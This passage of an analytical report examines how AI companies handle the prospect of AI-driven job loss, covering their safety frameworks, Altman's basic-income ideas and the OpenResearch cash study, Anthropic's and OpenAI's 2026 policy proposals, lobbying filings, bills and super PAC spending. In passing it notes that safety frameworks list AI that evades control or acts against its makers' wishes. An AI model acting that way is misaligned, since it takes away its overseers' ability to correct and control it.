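| Google | Bard, February 2023 | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, AI that evades control |
| Meta | Assistant in its messaging apps, September 2023 | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons |
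| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot, March 2023 | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy |

None of the companies warned of job losses when announcing these products, and none of the frameworks lists job loss among its main dangers. We can infer little from the launches, since few companies advertise the harm a product might do. Anthropic's launch is the most striking because the company presented Claude 4 as a step toward a "virtual collaborator" only days before Dario Amodei warned that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear.

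The omission of job loss is easier to excuse in the frameworks, because the companies wrote them for sudden catastrophes. But OpenAI counts hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage as severe harm, and if 10 million people lost jobs paying $60,000 a year, they would lose $600 billion in wages annually. One threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reaches it, the policy requires stronger security and an analysis of whether the model might act against its makers' wishes, but includes no provision for the researchers whose work could be automated.

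OpenAI's model reports offer a fairer comparison, because they are the same kind of document from the same company. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI included a section on economic impacts and warned that GPT-4 or later models might automate certain jobs and displace workers. Its August 2025 report on GPT-5, a more capable model, has no such section. OpenAI had stopped treating job loss as a risk to report when it releases a model, but it wasn't hiding the subject, since Altman talked about jobs in public throughout that period. Some people say OpenAI held back finished research on jobs, which would be a more serious silence.

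Listeners can increasingly expect companies to discuss AI and labor on earnings calls. Lichtenberg reports that more than half of the information technology companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, mentioned the two together on their calls about the third quarter of 2026. A company that sells AI to employers would now stand out if it avoided the subject. Even so, Jassy made his October 2025 remark in reply to a question about headcount.

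### Two mentions instead of twelve

Counting words is another way to look for silence. Noah Smith of Noahpinion counted two uses of the term AGI in OpenAI's 2026 principles, compared with twelve in its 2018 Charter. OpenAI defines AGI by performance at paid work, so each use reminds an informed reader of the company's goal.

The count supports Smith's modest conclusion that OpenAI talks about AGI less. It doesn't show that the company has given up the goal, and Smith notes that its mission still includes the same definition. A writer can state an aim as firmly once as twelve times, and replacing "AGI" with "superintelligence" lowers the count while making the ambition larger. The count also depends on each text's length and purpose.

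Smith mentions that OpenAI removed a clause about AGI from its agreement with Microsoft, so the term no longer determines what OpenAI owes Microsoft. This is harder to dismiss as a matter of wording than a word dropped from a statement of principles, because OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to change the contract. But the clause governed business obligations between the two companies, and its removal doesn't show how many people OpenAI expects to be out of work.

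## What do the companies propose for people who lose their work?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published plans for supporting people who lose work to AI, and both rely mostly on governments to act. Over ten years, Sam Altman has gone from favoring cash for everyone to favoring shares in companies or in computing power. Anthropic's plan, published in June 2026, is more detailed, and its proposals depend on the unemployment rate.

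### Cash for everyone, then a tax on companies and land

In January 2016, soon after co-founding OpenAI, Altman advertised on Y Combinator's website for someone to run a five-year study of basic income. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Altman (2016) wrote in *Basic Income* that he was "fairly confident" the country would someday adopt some version of it, as technology eliminated traditional jobs and created massive new wealth. He wanted to know whether people with a guaranteed income would "sit around and play video games" or create new things, whether they would be happy, and whether they would produce more value than they received.

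Before the results came in, *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) proposed a much larger program called the American Equity Fund. Companies above a certain size would give the fund new shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year, and owners of private land would pay it 2.5 percent of the land's value in dollars. The fund would distribute both to every citizen over 18.

Altman estimated that a 2.5 percent annual tax on companies and land would, after a decade, give each of 250 million adults about $13,500 a year. He assumed that the value of US companies ($50 trillion) and land ($30 trillion) would double, then took off 15 percent because the tax would lower it. Taxing the remaining $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or $13,600 per adult. About $8,500 of this would arrive as shares, which people without a salary would have to sell to pay the rent.

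Existing shareholders would pay for the first part, because the new shares would dilute theirs. Landowners, including ordinary homeowners, would pay for the second. Altman preferred taking shares to taxing profits because companies can hide profits or move them abroad, and because citizens who own shares want companies to do well. He conceded that companies might respond by paying money out to shareholders instead of investing it. He expected $13,500 to buy much more by then because AI would have lowered prices.

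### What happened when people got $1,000 a month

OpenResearch, the nonprofit that grew out of Altman's 2016 request, enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in parts of Texas and Illinois, including Dallas and Chicago. Their household incomes averaged about $29,900. For three years, 1,000 of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month, and the other 2,000, the control group, received $50 a month. According to a University of Toronto newsletter, OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million participants received.

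*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payments reduced labor market participation by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners reduced their hours by about as much. Excluding the payments, recipients' incomes were about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's.

These results answer most of Altman's questions, though not as he had hoped. Recipients spent the freed time mainly on leisure. They showed more interest in starting a business but were no more likely to start one, and they didn't find better jobs. They felt better than the control group in the first year, but not in the second or third. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents. Still, most people's working lives changed little, so the study doesn't support the fear that $1,000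 a month makes people give up work in large numbers.

Recipients mostly spent the money on ordinary things. The largest increases in monthly spending OpenResearch reports were $65 for food and drink, $52 for rent and $49 for transportation. In *Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found almost no effect on net worth, because more debt offset recipients' modest savings. OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study Executive Summary* (2024) acknowledges that cash alone can't solve problems such as chronic illness, a lack of childcare or expensive housing.

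The study is much less informative about a country in which AI has taken the jobs. Its participants knew the payments would stop, and they lived in an economy where employers were hiring and low-paid workers' wages were rising fast. A small drop in working hours is a problem when employers want more workers. If they don't, the drop hardly matters, and it is more important whether anyone can live on $12,000 a year.

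### Computing power, wealth and a "high" income

Altman was already moving away from cash when the study's results appeared in July 2024. Shortly before, he had proposed "universal basic compute" on the All-In podcast, Business Insider reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. Compute is processing time on the chips that run AI. "Everybody gets like a slice of GPT-7's compute," he said, and they could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. He later suggested a "compute budget" for all, The Decoder reported.

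By July 2025, Sam Altman preferred "Universal Basic Wealth", an ownership share in what AI produces. His reason, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, is that people want agency and a stake in the future, not just a monthly check. Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* quotes him as saying that a fixed payment "does not get at what we're really going to need", which is why he believes in universal basic income less than he once did. He now wants "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else".

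Ownership gives people more than a fixed payment would if AI companies do extremely well, but people also bear the risk that its value falls. If someone rents out their slice of compute for $1,000 a month and the price of computing halves, their income from it drops to $500 while their housing costs stay the same. People with savings or a salary can absorb that loss, but people who have lost their jobs are the least able to. Weeks also objects that safety nets run by companies would make people dependent on those companies, and argues for legislation and progressive taxes instead.

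Elon Musk uses the term "universal high income" for an income that would support a comfortable life, whereas a basic income would cover only necessities. This fits his forecast that work will become optional, but the term doesn't specify the amount or who would pay. At a hypothetical $50,000 a year, paying 250 million adults would cost $12.5 trillion, more than the almost $12 trillion that all US workers together earned in 2024, according to Prospect. A high income for everyone would therefore require either a vastly larger economy or far lower prices, as well as a way to get the money from those who own the machines.

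### Anthropic's plan at 5 percent unemployment

Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) sorts its proposals for the US government into three tiers by unemployment rate: about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and above any past peak. Anthropic wants the government to start by collecting better data (including compulsory reports from AI companies), creating a small unit to watch for trouble, and repairing the unemployment insurance systems that were overwhelmed during the pandemic. US unemployment was below 5 percent when the framework came out, so only the first tier applied.

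The main proposal in that tier is a universal capital account, an investment account for every citizen that pays out a share of economic growth. The US government already seeds such accounts for newborns. Anthropic would extend them to young adults and workers in the most exposed occupations, then to everyone of working age, and let people withdraw money to retrain or relocate. Anthropic says in its announcement that the accounts can currently hold only index funds, and that it wants to allow stakes in AI companies too. Those stakes might act as insurance by paying most when AI replaces most labor, as long as competition doesn't eliminate the AI companies' profits.

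Anthropic admits that the accounts won't cushion job losses in the near term. Dario Amodei's forecast for entry-level jobs covers at most five years. In that time, a hypothetical account that starts with $1,000 and earns 7 percent a year would grow to about $1,400.

Wage insurance works faster. It pays people part of the difference when they lose a job and accept one that pays less. Here is an example with invented figures:

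1. A claims analyst earning $60,000 loses her job and finds another at $48,000, a gap of $12,000.
2. The government pays half the gap, $6,000 a year, but caps the payment at $5,000.
3. She has $53,000 a year for two years. Then the payments stop and she lives on $48,000.

The insurance costs the government $10,000. If she would otherwise have stayed unemployed, each month earlier she starts work saves perhaps $1,700 in unemployment benefits and brings in $400 in income tax, so the insurance pays for itself if it gets her back to work about five months sooner. If she would have taken the job anyway, the government recovers none of the $10,000. Amodei's own June essay describes a more generous version that would pay the whole $12,000 difference.

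Anthropic proposes retention tax credits for companies that adopt AI but keep their workers and move them into substantially different roles. It also proposes training grants, better systems for matching people with jobs, and federal money for states that make it easier to enter licensed occupations. In the framework, Anthropic is unusually open about weak or contrary evidence (see the table).

| Tier | Instrument | Who pays | Weakness or contrary evidence that Anthropic cites |
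|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Capital accounts | Federal government, possibly with AI companies' shares | They grow too slowly to make up for permanent job loss that comes soon |
| 5% | Wage insurance | Government | Canadian and German studies were less encouraging than US ones |
| 5% | Retention tax credits | Taxpayers | They can prop up unproductive firms; risk of fraud and noncompliance |
| 5% | Training grants | Government | Traditional government retraining has a mixed record |
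| 5% | Job matching | Government | Modest effects on re-employment |
| 10% | Longer unemployment insurance | Government | Present triggers can act late and unevenly |
| 10% | Help for hard-hit industries | Government | Counseling and job-search help raise earnings modestly |
| 10% | Slower displacement | Firms, or taxpayers if the government offers incentives | A firm that slows down alone loses its market |

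### At 10 percent and beyond

If unemployment reached about 10 percent, Anthropic would prioritize unemployment insurance that lasts longer and extends automatically in every state, so that Congress wouldn't have to pass emergency laws. It cites evidence that longer benefits in the last two downturns did little to stop people from looking for work. People who use up their benefits would get monthly payments for basic needs, and so would new graduates who have searched for a documented period without finding a job. Recipients who go into fields with shortages, such as elder care and teaching, would get more.

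The payments for graduates fill an important gap, but they come late. The framework opens with evidence that young workers in exposed occupations are already doing worse. Someone who has never had a job gets nothing from wage insurance and usually can't claim unemployment benefits. Under the first tier, she could get training and a small investment account, but nothing to live on. New graduates are a small part of the labor force, so they could do badly for a few years without the unemployment rate getting near 10 percent. Anthropic does tell governments to watch other signals, including labor force participation, underemployment and wages.

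Also at this tier, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives that "manage the pace of displacement" at individual firms, but it doesn't specify them. A rule might, for example, limit how many jobs a company can automate in a year or require long notice. Anthropic insists that any such rule apply to the whole field.

The third tier begins when unemployment exceeds "historical peaks", but Anthropic gives no percentage. If that means the level of the Great Depression, when about a quarter of US workers were unemployed, even the 20 percent at the top of Amodei's 2025 forecast wouldn't reach it. Anthropic imagines a period of record output in which people search for work for years. Its proposal would keep extending unemployment insurance, but payments would gradually converge on the same minimum for everyone. A lawyer and a cashier who had been out of work for three years would get about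 the same amount, because it becomes hard to justify basing payments on salaries people earned long ago.

These payments would also need new taxes, since the United States taxes labor more heavily than capital. In a hypothetical economy that produces 100, workers receive 60 and pay 30 percent in tax, while owners receive 40 and pay 15 percent. The government collects 24. If AI raises output to 120 but workers' income falls to 48, the government collects 25.2. Output has grown by 20 percent but revenue by only 5 percent, while far more people need support.

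Anthropic lists possible sources of money: higher capital gains taxes, taxes on consumption, taxes on the digital sector, and levies on AI use based on computing power, revenue or tokens (the small units of text that models process). The money could pay for a UBI, a national investment fund, shares in AI companies for workers, much larger capital accounts, or more jobs in teaching and care for people who still want to work. But Anthropic is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" at this tier. In his June essay, Amodei is slightly more definite about the need for long-term income support and suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" could finance a UBI.

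### The $200 million pledge

Along with the framework, Anthropic pledged $200 million for an Economic Futures Research Fund, which is to pay for large trials and evaluations of promising policies, and $150 million for a national fellowship program for people early in their careers. The research money could be useful because the evidence for several of Anthropic's own proposals is mixed. The $200 million would cover the cash payments in about five studies the size of OpenResearch's. The fund isn't for displaced workers, though some might receive money by taking part in a trial.

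Anthropic's June announcement named no recipients and gave no payment schedule, but the company said it would soon have more to share about a first pilot program. The pledge becomes a costly signal as Anthropic pays out the money, but the announcement can't show how much it has paid.

### OpenAI's list

OpenAI published its proposals in April 2026, two months before Anthropic, in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which describes them as "intentionally early and exploratory". The most ambitious is a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that OpenAI doesn't specify where the fund's first money would come from. OpenAI also suggests, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), that policymakers could raise more tax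 from capital gains, corporate income and "automated labor".

| | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A share in growth | Individual capital accounts, which could hold AI companies' shares | A public fund whose returns could go to citizens |
| Income after job loss | Wage insurance; longer benefits at about 10% unemployment | A temporary, larger safety net that starts automatically past set thresholds |
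| Keeping people in work | Tax credits for retaining staff; rules on pace at about 10% | Trials of a 32-hour week at full pay; small grants for starting businesses |
| New work | Care, education and other human-facing jobs | Care, education and community services |
| Benefits between jobs | Better unemployment insurance systems | Health and retirement benefits that move with the worker |
| New taxes | Candidates for the third tier | Options, with no rates |
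| The company's own money | $350 million pledged | $1 million in grants, up to $1 million in credits for using its models |

OpenAI and Anthropic both want help that starts automatically in a crisis, but only Anthropic attaches unemployment figures to its proposals. The commentary *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* calls automatic triggers an interesting idea but criticizes OpenAI for leaving out the thresholds, the measures and the source of the money.

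OpenAI proposes a shorter working week, but Anthropic's framework does not. If AI cuts a ten-person team's work from 400 hours a week to 320, the employer can dismiss two people or let all ten work 32 hours for the same pay. With the shorter week nobody loses a job, but the employer doesn't save a fifth of the team's wages. OpenAI wants to offer employers incentives to try this, but many would probably still choose to cut jobs unless the incentives were large.

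In August, OpenAI awarded its grants to 14 projects, which are due to report results in 2027. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes a project by the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, to design "livelihood insurance" that would pay out when a whole occupation changes. This insurance could help people well before national unemployment reaches 10 percent. Other grants have little to do with jobs, such as one for testing AI that organizes patients' records in Brazilian hospitals.

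A larger offer may come from Altman's talks with the US government. According to Fortune (2026), he had been privately pitching a government stake well before Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill in June to take half of the largest AI companies' stock for a public fund. In July, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that OpenAI might give the government 5 percent of its shares, and that the goal was for other AI companies to give as much, though the talks were very preliminary. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would. The government would probably need permission from Congress to hold the shares (Fortune, 2026).

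Sanders's office valued its fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year. On the same assumptions, a 5 percent stake in all those companies would pay about $100 a year. The Algorithm, a newsletter from MIT Technology Review, calls Altman's 2021 plan the more radical one, and the figures support this. He wanted 2.5 percent a year from all large companies, so the 5 percent he is now discussing equals two years of that tax, paid once and only by AI companies.

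### Preparing for job losses, or passing on the bill?

Gardels, who edits Noema Magazine, thinks people should take OpenAI's paper seriously even though it serves the company's interests, because politicians have produced nothing as comprehensive. His argument is a reasonable defense of both companies. If they expect many people to lose work, it is better that they say so and suggest what to do. Modern benefit systems and better data would be worth having even if the forecasts are wrong. Only governments can tax a whole economy and support millions of people, so a plan isn't evasive just because it relies on them.

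Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, reads the same paper as an advertisement in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (2026). He argues that it draws attention away from what OpenAI does now and toward a future of abundance that requires the infrastructure OpenAI wants built, partly with public subsidies. He also objects that a public wealth fund would tie social programs to the AI industry's success. Voters who depend on a dividend from AI companies may hesitate to regulate them, and this worry applies equally to Anthropic's capital accounts. Prospect suggests such a fund might best be understood as a way to fend off regulation, or even as a bribe.

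Other critics ask who would have power over the decisions. An opinion piece, *Congress should create a public AI wealth fund*, predicts that the industry will use cash payments as a "release valve" for public anger, and that the payments would weaken workers' bargaining power. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* points out that American workers won the original New Deal through decades of strikes and organizing, while OpenAI invokes it without mentioning collective bargaining. Workers who can bargain over how their employer uses AI may keep their jobs instead of receiving a dividend as compensation for losing them.

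Anthropic writes that it can't say how much displacement will happen, and it proposes tax credits and rules on pace to prevent some of it, so the charge that the companies treat displacement as settled doesn't fit its framework well. OpenAI's proposed shorter week would also save jobs. But neither company offers to sell less AI to employers who want to cut staff. Anthropic argues that a firm that slows down alone loses business to its rivals. That is probably true, but the argument also lets Anthropic carry on until a government acts.

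The charge that the companies leave others to pay is stronger. In Anthropic's first two tiers, the public pays for nearly everything. Special taxes on AI appear only in the third, as ideas for study, and by then millions of people would have been out of work for a long time. A public stake doesn't guarantee that the companies pay for the damage either, because policymakers would still have to decide how to use any income from it (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic says it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends and to pay its "fair share", but it doesn't say what share would be fair. Altman named a rate in 2021, when OpenAI had little revenue and hadn't released ChatGPT, but OpenAI's 2026 paper doesn't give one. At a valuation of $1 trillion, the 2021 rate would cost OpenAI's shareholders $25 billion a year.

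## What do the companies ask lawmakers to do about jobs?

AI companies lobby the US government mainly about chips, energy, copyright, children's safety and government contracts. When most of them bring up jobs, they talk about worker training. Anthropic is the main exception, and by mid-2026 it was lobbying on three bills about AI and jobs. But it has asked Congress for much stricter rules on dangerous models than on job losses.

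### What they spend and which issues they list

Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report each quarter how much they spent and which issues they raised. Meta spent more on lobbying than any other big technology company in every quarter of 2025. It led again in the third quarter of 2026 with $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

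OpenAI and Anthropic spend less on lobbying, but their budgets are growing faster. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta outspends other tech giants in Q1 2025 lobbying* (2025), and $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, more than five times as much, according to Quartz (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) discusses this growth alongside public fears about AI, including mass unemployment.

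The 2025 figures in the table come from two Axios articles, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

| Company | July–September 2025 | A later quarter | Issues related to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | $5.9 million (July–September 2026) | AI training for workers, visas, a commission on the future economy |
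| Amazon | $4.4 million | $4.4 million (April–June 2026) | None that reporters mentioned |
| Google | $3.6 million | $3.4 million (October–December 2025) | Digital skills and workforce development |
| Microsoft | $2.0 million | $2.4 million (October–December 2025) | Workforce development and economic data, through LinkedIn |
| Anthropic | $1.0 million | $2.0 million (April–June 2026) | AI's effects on the workforce and economy, three bills |
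| OpenAI | $0.9 million | $1.2 million (April–June 2026) | Workforce development, through an outside firm |

Google and Meta both lobbied on training workers for AI in early 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Meta's list of issues for that quarter, which Quiver Quantitative (2026) reproduces, covers dozens of bills on subjects from child safety to undersea cables. Two entries come close to employment: a bill for a commission on the "economy of the future" and visas for high-tech workers, which companies usually want because they can't find enough people.

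Microsoft's subsidiary LinkedIn went into more detail in its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June, which listed workforce development, economic data, "skills-first hiring" and the renewal of the main federal law on job training. LinkedIn has data and services to sell on these subjects, but they also matter to people looking for work.

OpenAI's requests on jobs are harder to identify. On one page of the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025, it listed AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy as subjects, and named the Labor Department among the agencies its lobbyists had contacted. None of those subjects explains why they contacted that department. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI paid the law firm Akin Gump $80,000 to lobby on AI legislation, data centers, and "AI and workforce development", according to the Revolving Door Project.

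Spotlight PA (2026) lists data centers, the power grid and energy production among Amazon's lobbying subjects, and Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) adds taxes and telehealth, among others. Neither mentions labor, though both give only part of the list. In his June essay, Dario Amodei called public hostility to data centers largely "a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI". If he is right, a company that pays for a new power line will reduce local opposition less than it hopes.

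Anthropic lists more about jobs in its lobbying reports than the other companies do. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for January to March lists the budgets of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which would have to measure job losses, and AI's effects on the workforce. In its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June, Anthropic added two more bills on work and assigned five of its seven lobbyists to labor issues.

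### What the filings leave out

A company reports one total for all its lobbying and doesn't divide it by issue. Anthropic's longest list for April to June has 25 entries, four of which concern work. An even split of the $1.97 million total among the entries would put about $315,000 toward jobs, but the actual amount could be much lower or higher.

A company must also name the bills it lobbies on, but it doesn't have to say whether it wants them passed, changed or stopped. The official form uses the same code for labor and antitrust, so counting "labor" filings can overstate how much companies lobby about workers. For example, a firm working for Google used that code in a 2026 filing with the U.S. Senate to report lobbying about antitrust.

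The totals are also rough. According to ProPublica, lobbyists round to the nearest $10,000, small contracts don't have to be reported, and some organizations wrongly include money spent on state lobbying in their federal reports.

Lobbying disclosures may omit the most important conversations. Federal law treats an employee as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time, so a chief executive who has dinner with a senator doesn't normally count. Sam Altman could negotiate a government stake in OpenAI without being listed as a lobbyist. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* accuses Google of hiding its executives' lobbying by reporting through a subsidiary. Google replied that this was "a technical change" that followed other companies' practice and complied with the law.

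The filings are therefore better at showing that a company raised a subject than at showing how hard it pushed, or in which direction.

### What they asked for in 2025

The companies' letters to the government are more informative, because the companies have to say what they want in them. In early 2025, the White House invited proposals for a national AI Action Plan, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic replied in March.

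OpenAI made proposals in five areas: relief from state AI laws, export controls, copyright, infrastructure, and the government's own use of AI. Workers came up mainly under infrastructure, where OpenAI argued that building data centers and power plants would create jobs and help prepare people to work with AI. It proposed nothing for people whose work AI might take over. Google grouped its requests under investment in AI, faster government adoption, and rules abroad that favor innovation. It had no separate heading for workers either.

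Economic effects were one of the six areas Anthropic covered. It asked for better official data, for example through new questions in Census Bureau surveys, so that the government could see changes in the economy as they happened. The request was modest compared with the warning its chief executive gave Axios two months later, that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear.

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had concentrated on transparency laws, chip controls and data on AI's labor effects because, although these weren't enough, they "felt like all that was possible". He also defended collecting data, arguing that lawmakers are unlikely to write good policy about something they can't measure. That is a good argument for starting with data, but the government could have modernized unemployment insurance at the same time. Anthropic didn't make a detailed case for modernizing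 it until 2026.

The Trump administration's final plan, published in July 2025, told the Labor Department to study AI's effects on work and to fund rapid retraining. The administration wanted as little AI regulation as possible, but these measures went further to help displaced workers than OpenAI had asked.

By June 2026, Anthropic wanted binding law, but mainly to address dangers other than job loss. Amodei proposed that independent testers examine the most powerful models and that the government be able to block dangerous ones. He limited this power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that makes the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could not block a model just because it might put people out of work.

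There is a practical reason for the difference. A tester can check in a laboratory whether a model helps people make a virus, but nobody can test for unemployment before release, because it depends on what employers and customers do afterwards. Anthropic would support rules on the pace of displacement if unemployment reached about 10 percent. But by then millions of people would be out of work, whereas Anthropic wants the law on cyberattacks in place before the damage occurs.

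### Are training and growth a labor policy?

Companies that say little about unemployment can reply that they do have a labor policy, which is to train people to use AI and let the economy grow. This is a serious answer, because most people would rather have a job than receive benefits, and there will be jobs to train for if demand for new goods and services rises fast enough.

It is also what politicians already want to hear. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, examined about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. They sorted the responses to AI's effects on work that politicians mentioned:

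| Response | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Helping firms and governments adopt AI, and investing in it | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting it | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, such as unemployment benefits or a basic income | 2.3% |

Parties from left to right mentioned training at similar rates, while the few mentions of compensation came almost entirely from the left. A lobbyist who asks for training therefore offends hardly anyone. In the companies' defense, politicians themselves rarely called for compensation, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both written more about it than has been said in most parliaments.

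How much good training does depends on the program. In its framework, Anthropic cites mixed evidence on traditional government retraining but significant income gains from short programs connected to particular employers and industries. A laid-off bookkeeper who trains for a vacancy at a nearby hospital has a fair chance of getting it. A general course in using chatbots may also teach her something useful, but it benefits chatbot makers too, by making her a better customer.

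Retraining can't keep people employed if AI learns their new jobs too. Anthropic writes that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labor, "realistic combinations of retraining, job matching, and mobility policy may fail" to keep everyone employed. The companies that lobby only for training are in effect assuming that AI won't become such a substitute, which is odd for those trying to build AI that can do most human work.

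### Bills on reporting and taxing job losses

The bill most directly about displacement is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in November 2025. It would make large companies and federal agencies tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many posts they had left unfilled, because of AI. The department would publish the results.

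Counting unfilled posts would be an improvement, because existing layoff counts leave them out. Suppose an insurer lays off 40 claims handlers because of AI and leaves another 300 posts unfilled as people retire. A layoff count would include only the 40, but the total reported under the bill would be 340.

The weakness is that employers would decide for themselves which job losses were due to AI. If the insurer believes, or finds it convenient to believe, that AI changed jobs without eliminating any, it could report no losses. A legal duty to report would make lying riskier than it is in a press release, but it wouldn't resolve honest doubts about whether AI caused a particular loss.

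New York has already tried something simpler. Since March 2025, employers who give the state advance notice of a large layoff have had to say on the form whether automation, including AI, was a reason for it. By that summer, no employer had said yes. Either AI had caused none of those layoffs or employers preferred not to say so, and the state can't tell which from the form. The form also covers only mass layoffs, so it would miss the insurer's 300 empty posts.

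Tax proposals have made less progress. In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders warned in a report that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, and recommended a tax on large companies that replace workers with machines. He followed with a bill for a public fund in June 2026.

| Measure | What it does | Status in December 2026 | AI companies' positions |
|---|---|---|---|
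| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Employers report layoffs, hires, retraining and unfilled posts due to AI | Not law | Anthropic lobbied on it, but its filing gives no position |
| Economy of the Future Commission Act | Creates a commission on the future economy | Not law | Anthropic and Meta lobbied on it; their filings give no position |
| New York's layoff notice | Employers say whether automation was a reason | In force since March 2025 | None known |
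| Sanders's automation tax | Taxes large companies that replace workers | A recommendation | OpenAI has suggested related taxes without rates; in May 2025 Amodei floated a tax of perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models |
| Sanders's public fund | Takes half of the largest AI companies' stock | Not law | OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 percent |

Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

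Anthropic comes closest to supporting the Warner-Hawley approach. In its June framework, it asked for reporting requirements on "AI labs and firms—including Anthropic", covering how they deploy AI and how it affects their workers. It could easily go further by saying publicly whether it wants this bill passed. Outsiders would learn more from an endorsement than from the framework, because Anthropic's own customers would have to do the reporting, and some of them would rather not tell the government how many jobs Claude had replaced.

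### Campaign money

Much more money goes into elections than into lobbying. By July 2026, donors had committed at least $265 million through super PACs concerned with AI, according to Quartz. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates but can't give money to the candidates themselves.

The largest committee is Leading the Future, which favors light regulation of AI. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reported that it had $125 million by February 2026, much of it from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, co-founded by Marc Andreessen, is another major donor. Meta put $65 million into its own committees. Issue One (2025) names two of them, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project.

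Anthropic funds the other side. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). It gave another $20 million in late July, Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reported for the New York Post. The two donations come to about 11 times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. (Anthropic also has a conventional committee, AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates of both parties. Its money comes from employees, who can contribute up to $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).)

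Voters have learned little about AI and jobs from this spending. Sludge found that most of Leading the Future's advertisements for and against candidates had not mentioned AI. The cryptocurrency industry had used the same method in the previous election, when it spent heavily against lawmakers who wanted stronger consumer protection. A committee might choose this method because an advertisement praising AI could remind viewers of their worries about their jobs, while one about a candidate's record on another issue can still defeat that candidate.

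The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-sponsored an AI safety bill in New York, was one of Leading the Future's main targets. Groups affiliated with Anthropic put $10 million into the race, Earle reported, including $3 million from Public First Action, the super PAC that received Anthropic's donations. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

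Public First Action had spent little of its money by September. Its known advertising included about $100,000 supporting Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois congresswoman who had written in a candidate survey that government oversight was essential to deal with "the real harms AI can cause". Those harms could include unemployment, but the group chooses candidates for their support of safety rules, and a candidate can favor strict testing of AI models without having a plan for people who lose their jobs.

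Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is an exaggeration, given Anthropic's $40 million, though Leading the Future alone has about three times as much. Critics see self-interest on Anthropic's side too. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Expensive safety tests might hinder competitors, since a large developer can afford them more easily than a startup. Wage insurance or longer unemployment benefits wouldn't give Anthropic that advantage, and so far no committee on either side has made them a main campaign issue.

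## What do prospectuses and internal documents say about jobs?

AI companies tend to be blunter about replacing human work when writing to investors or colleagues than to the public. In those documents, they describe the work people do now as a market to win, and treat the people who might lose that work mainly as a source of trouble for the company.

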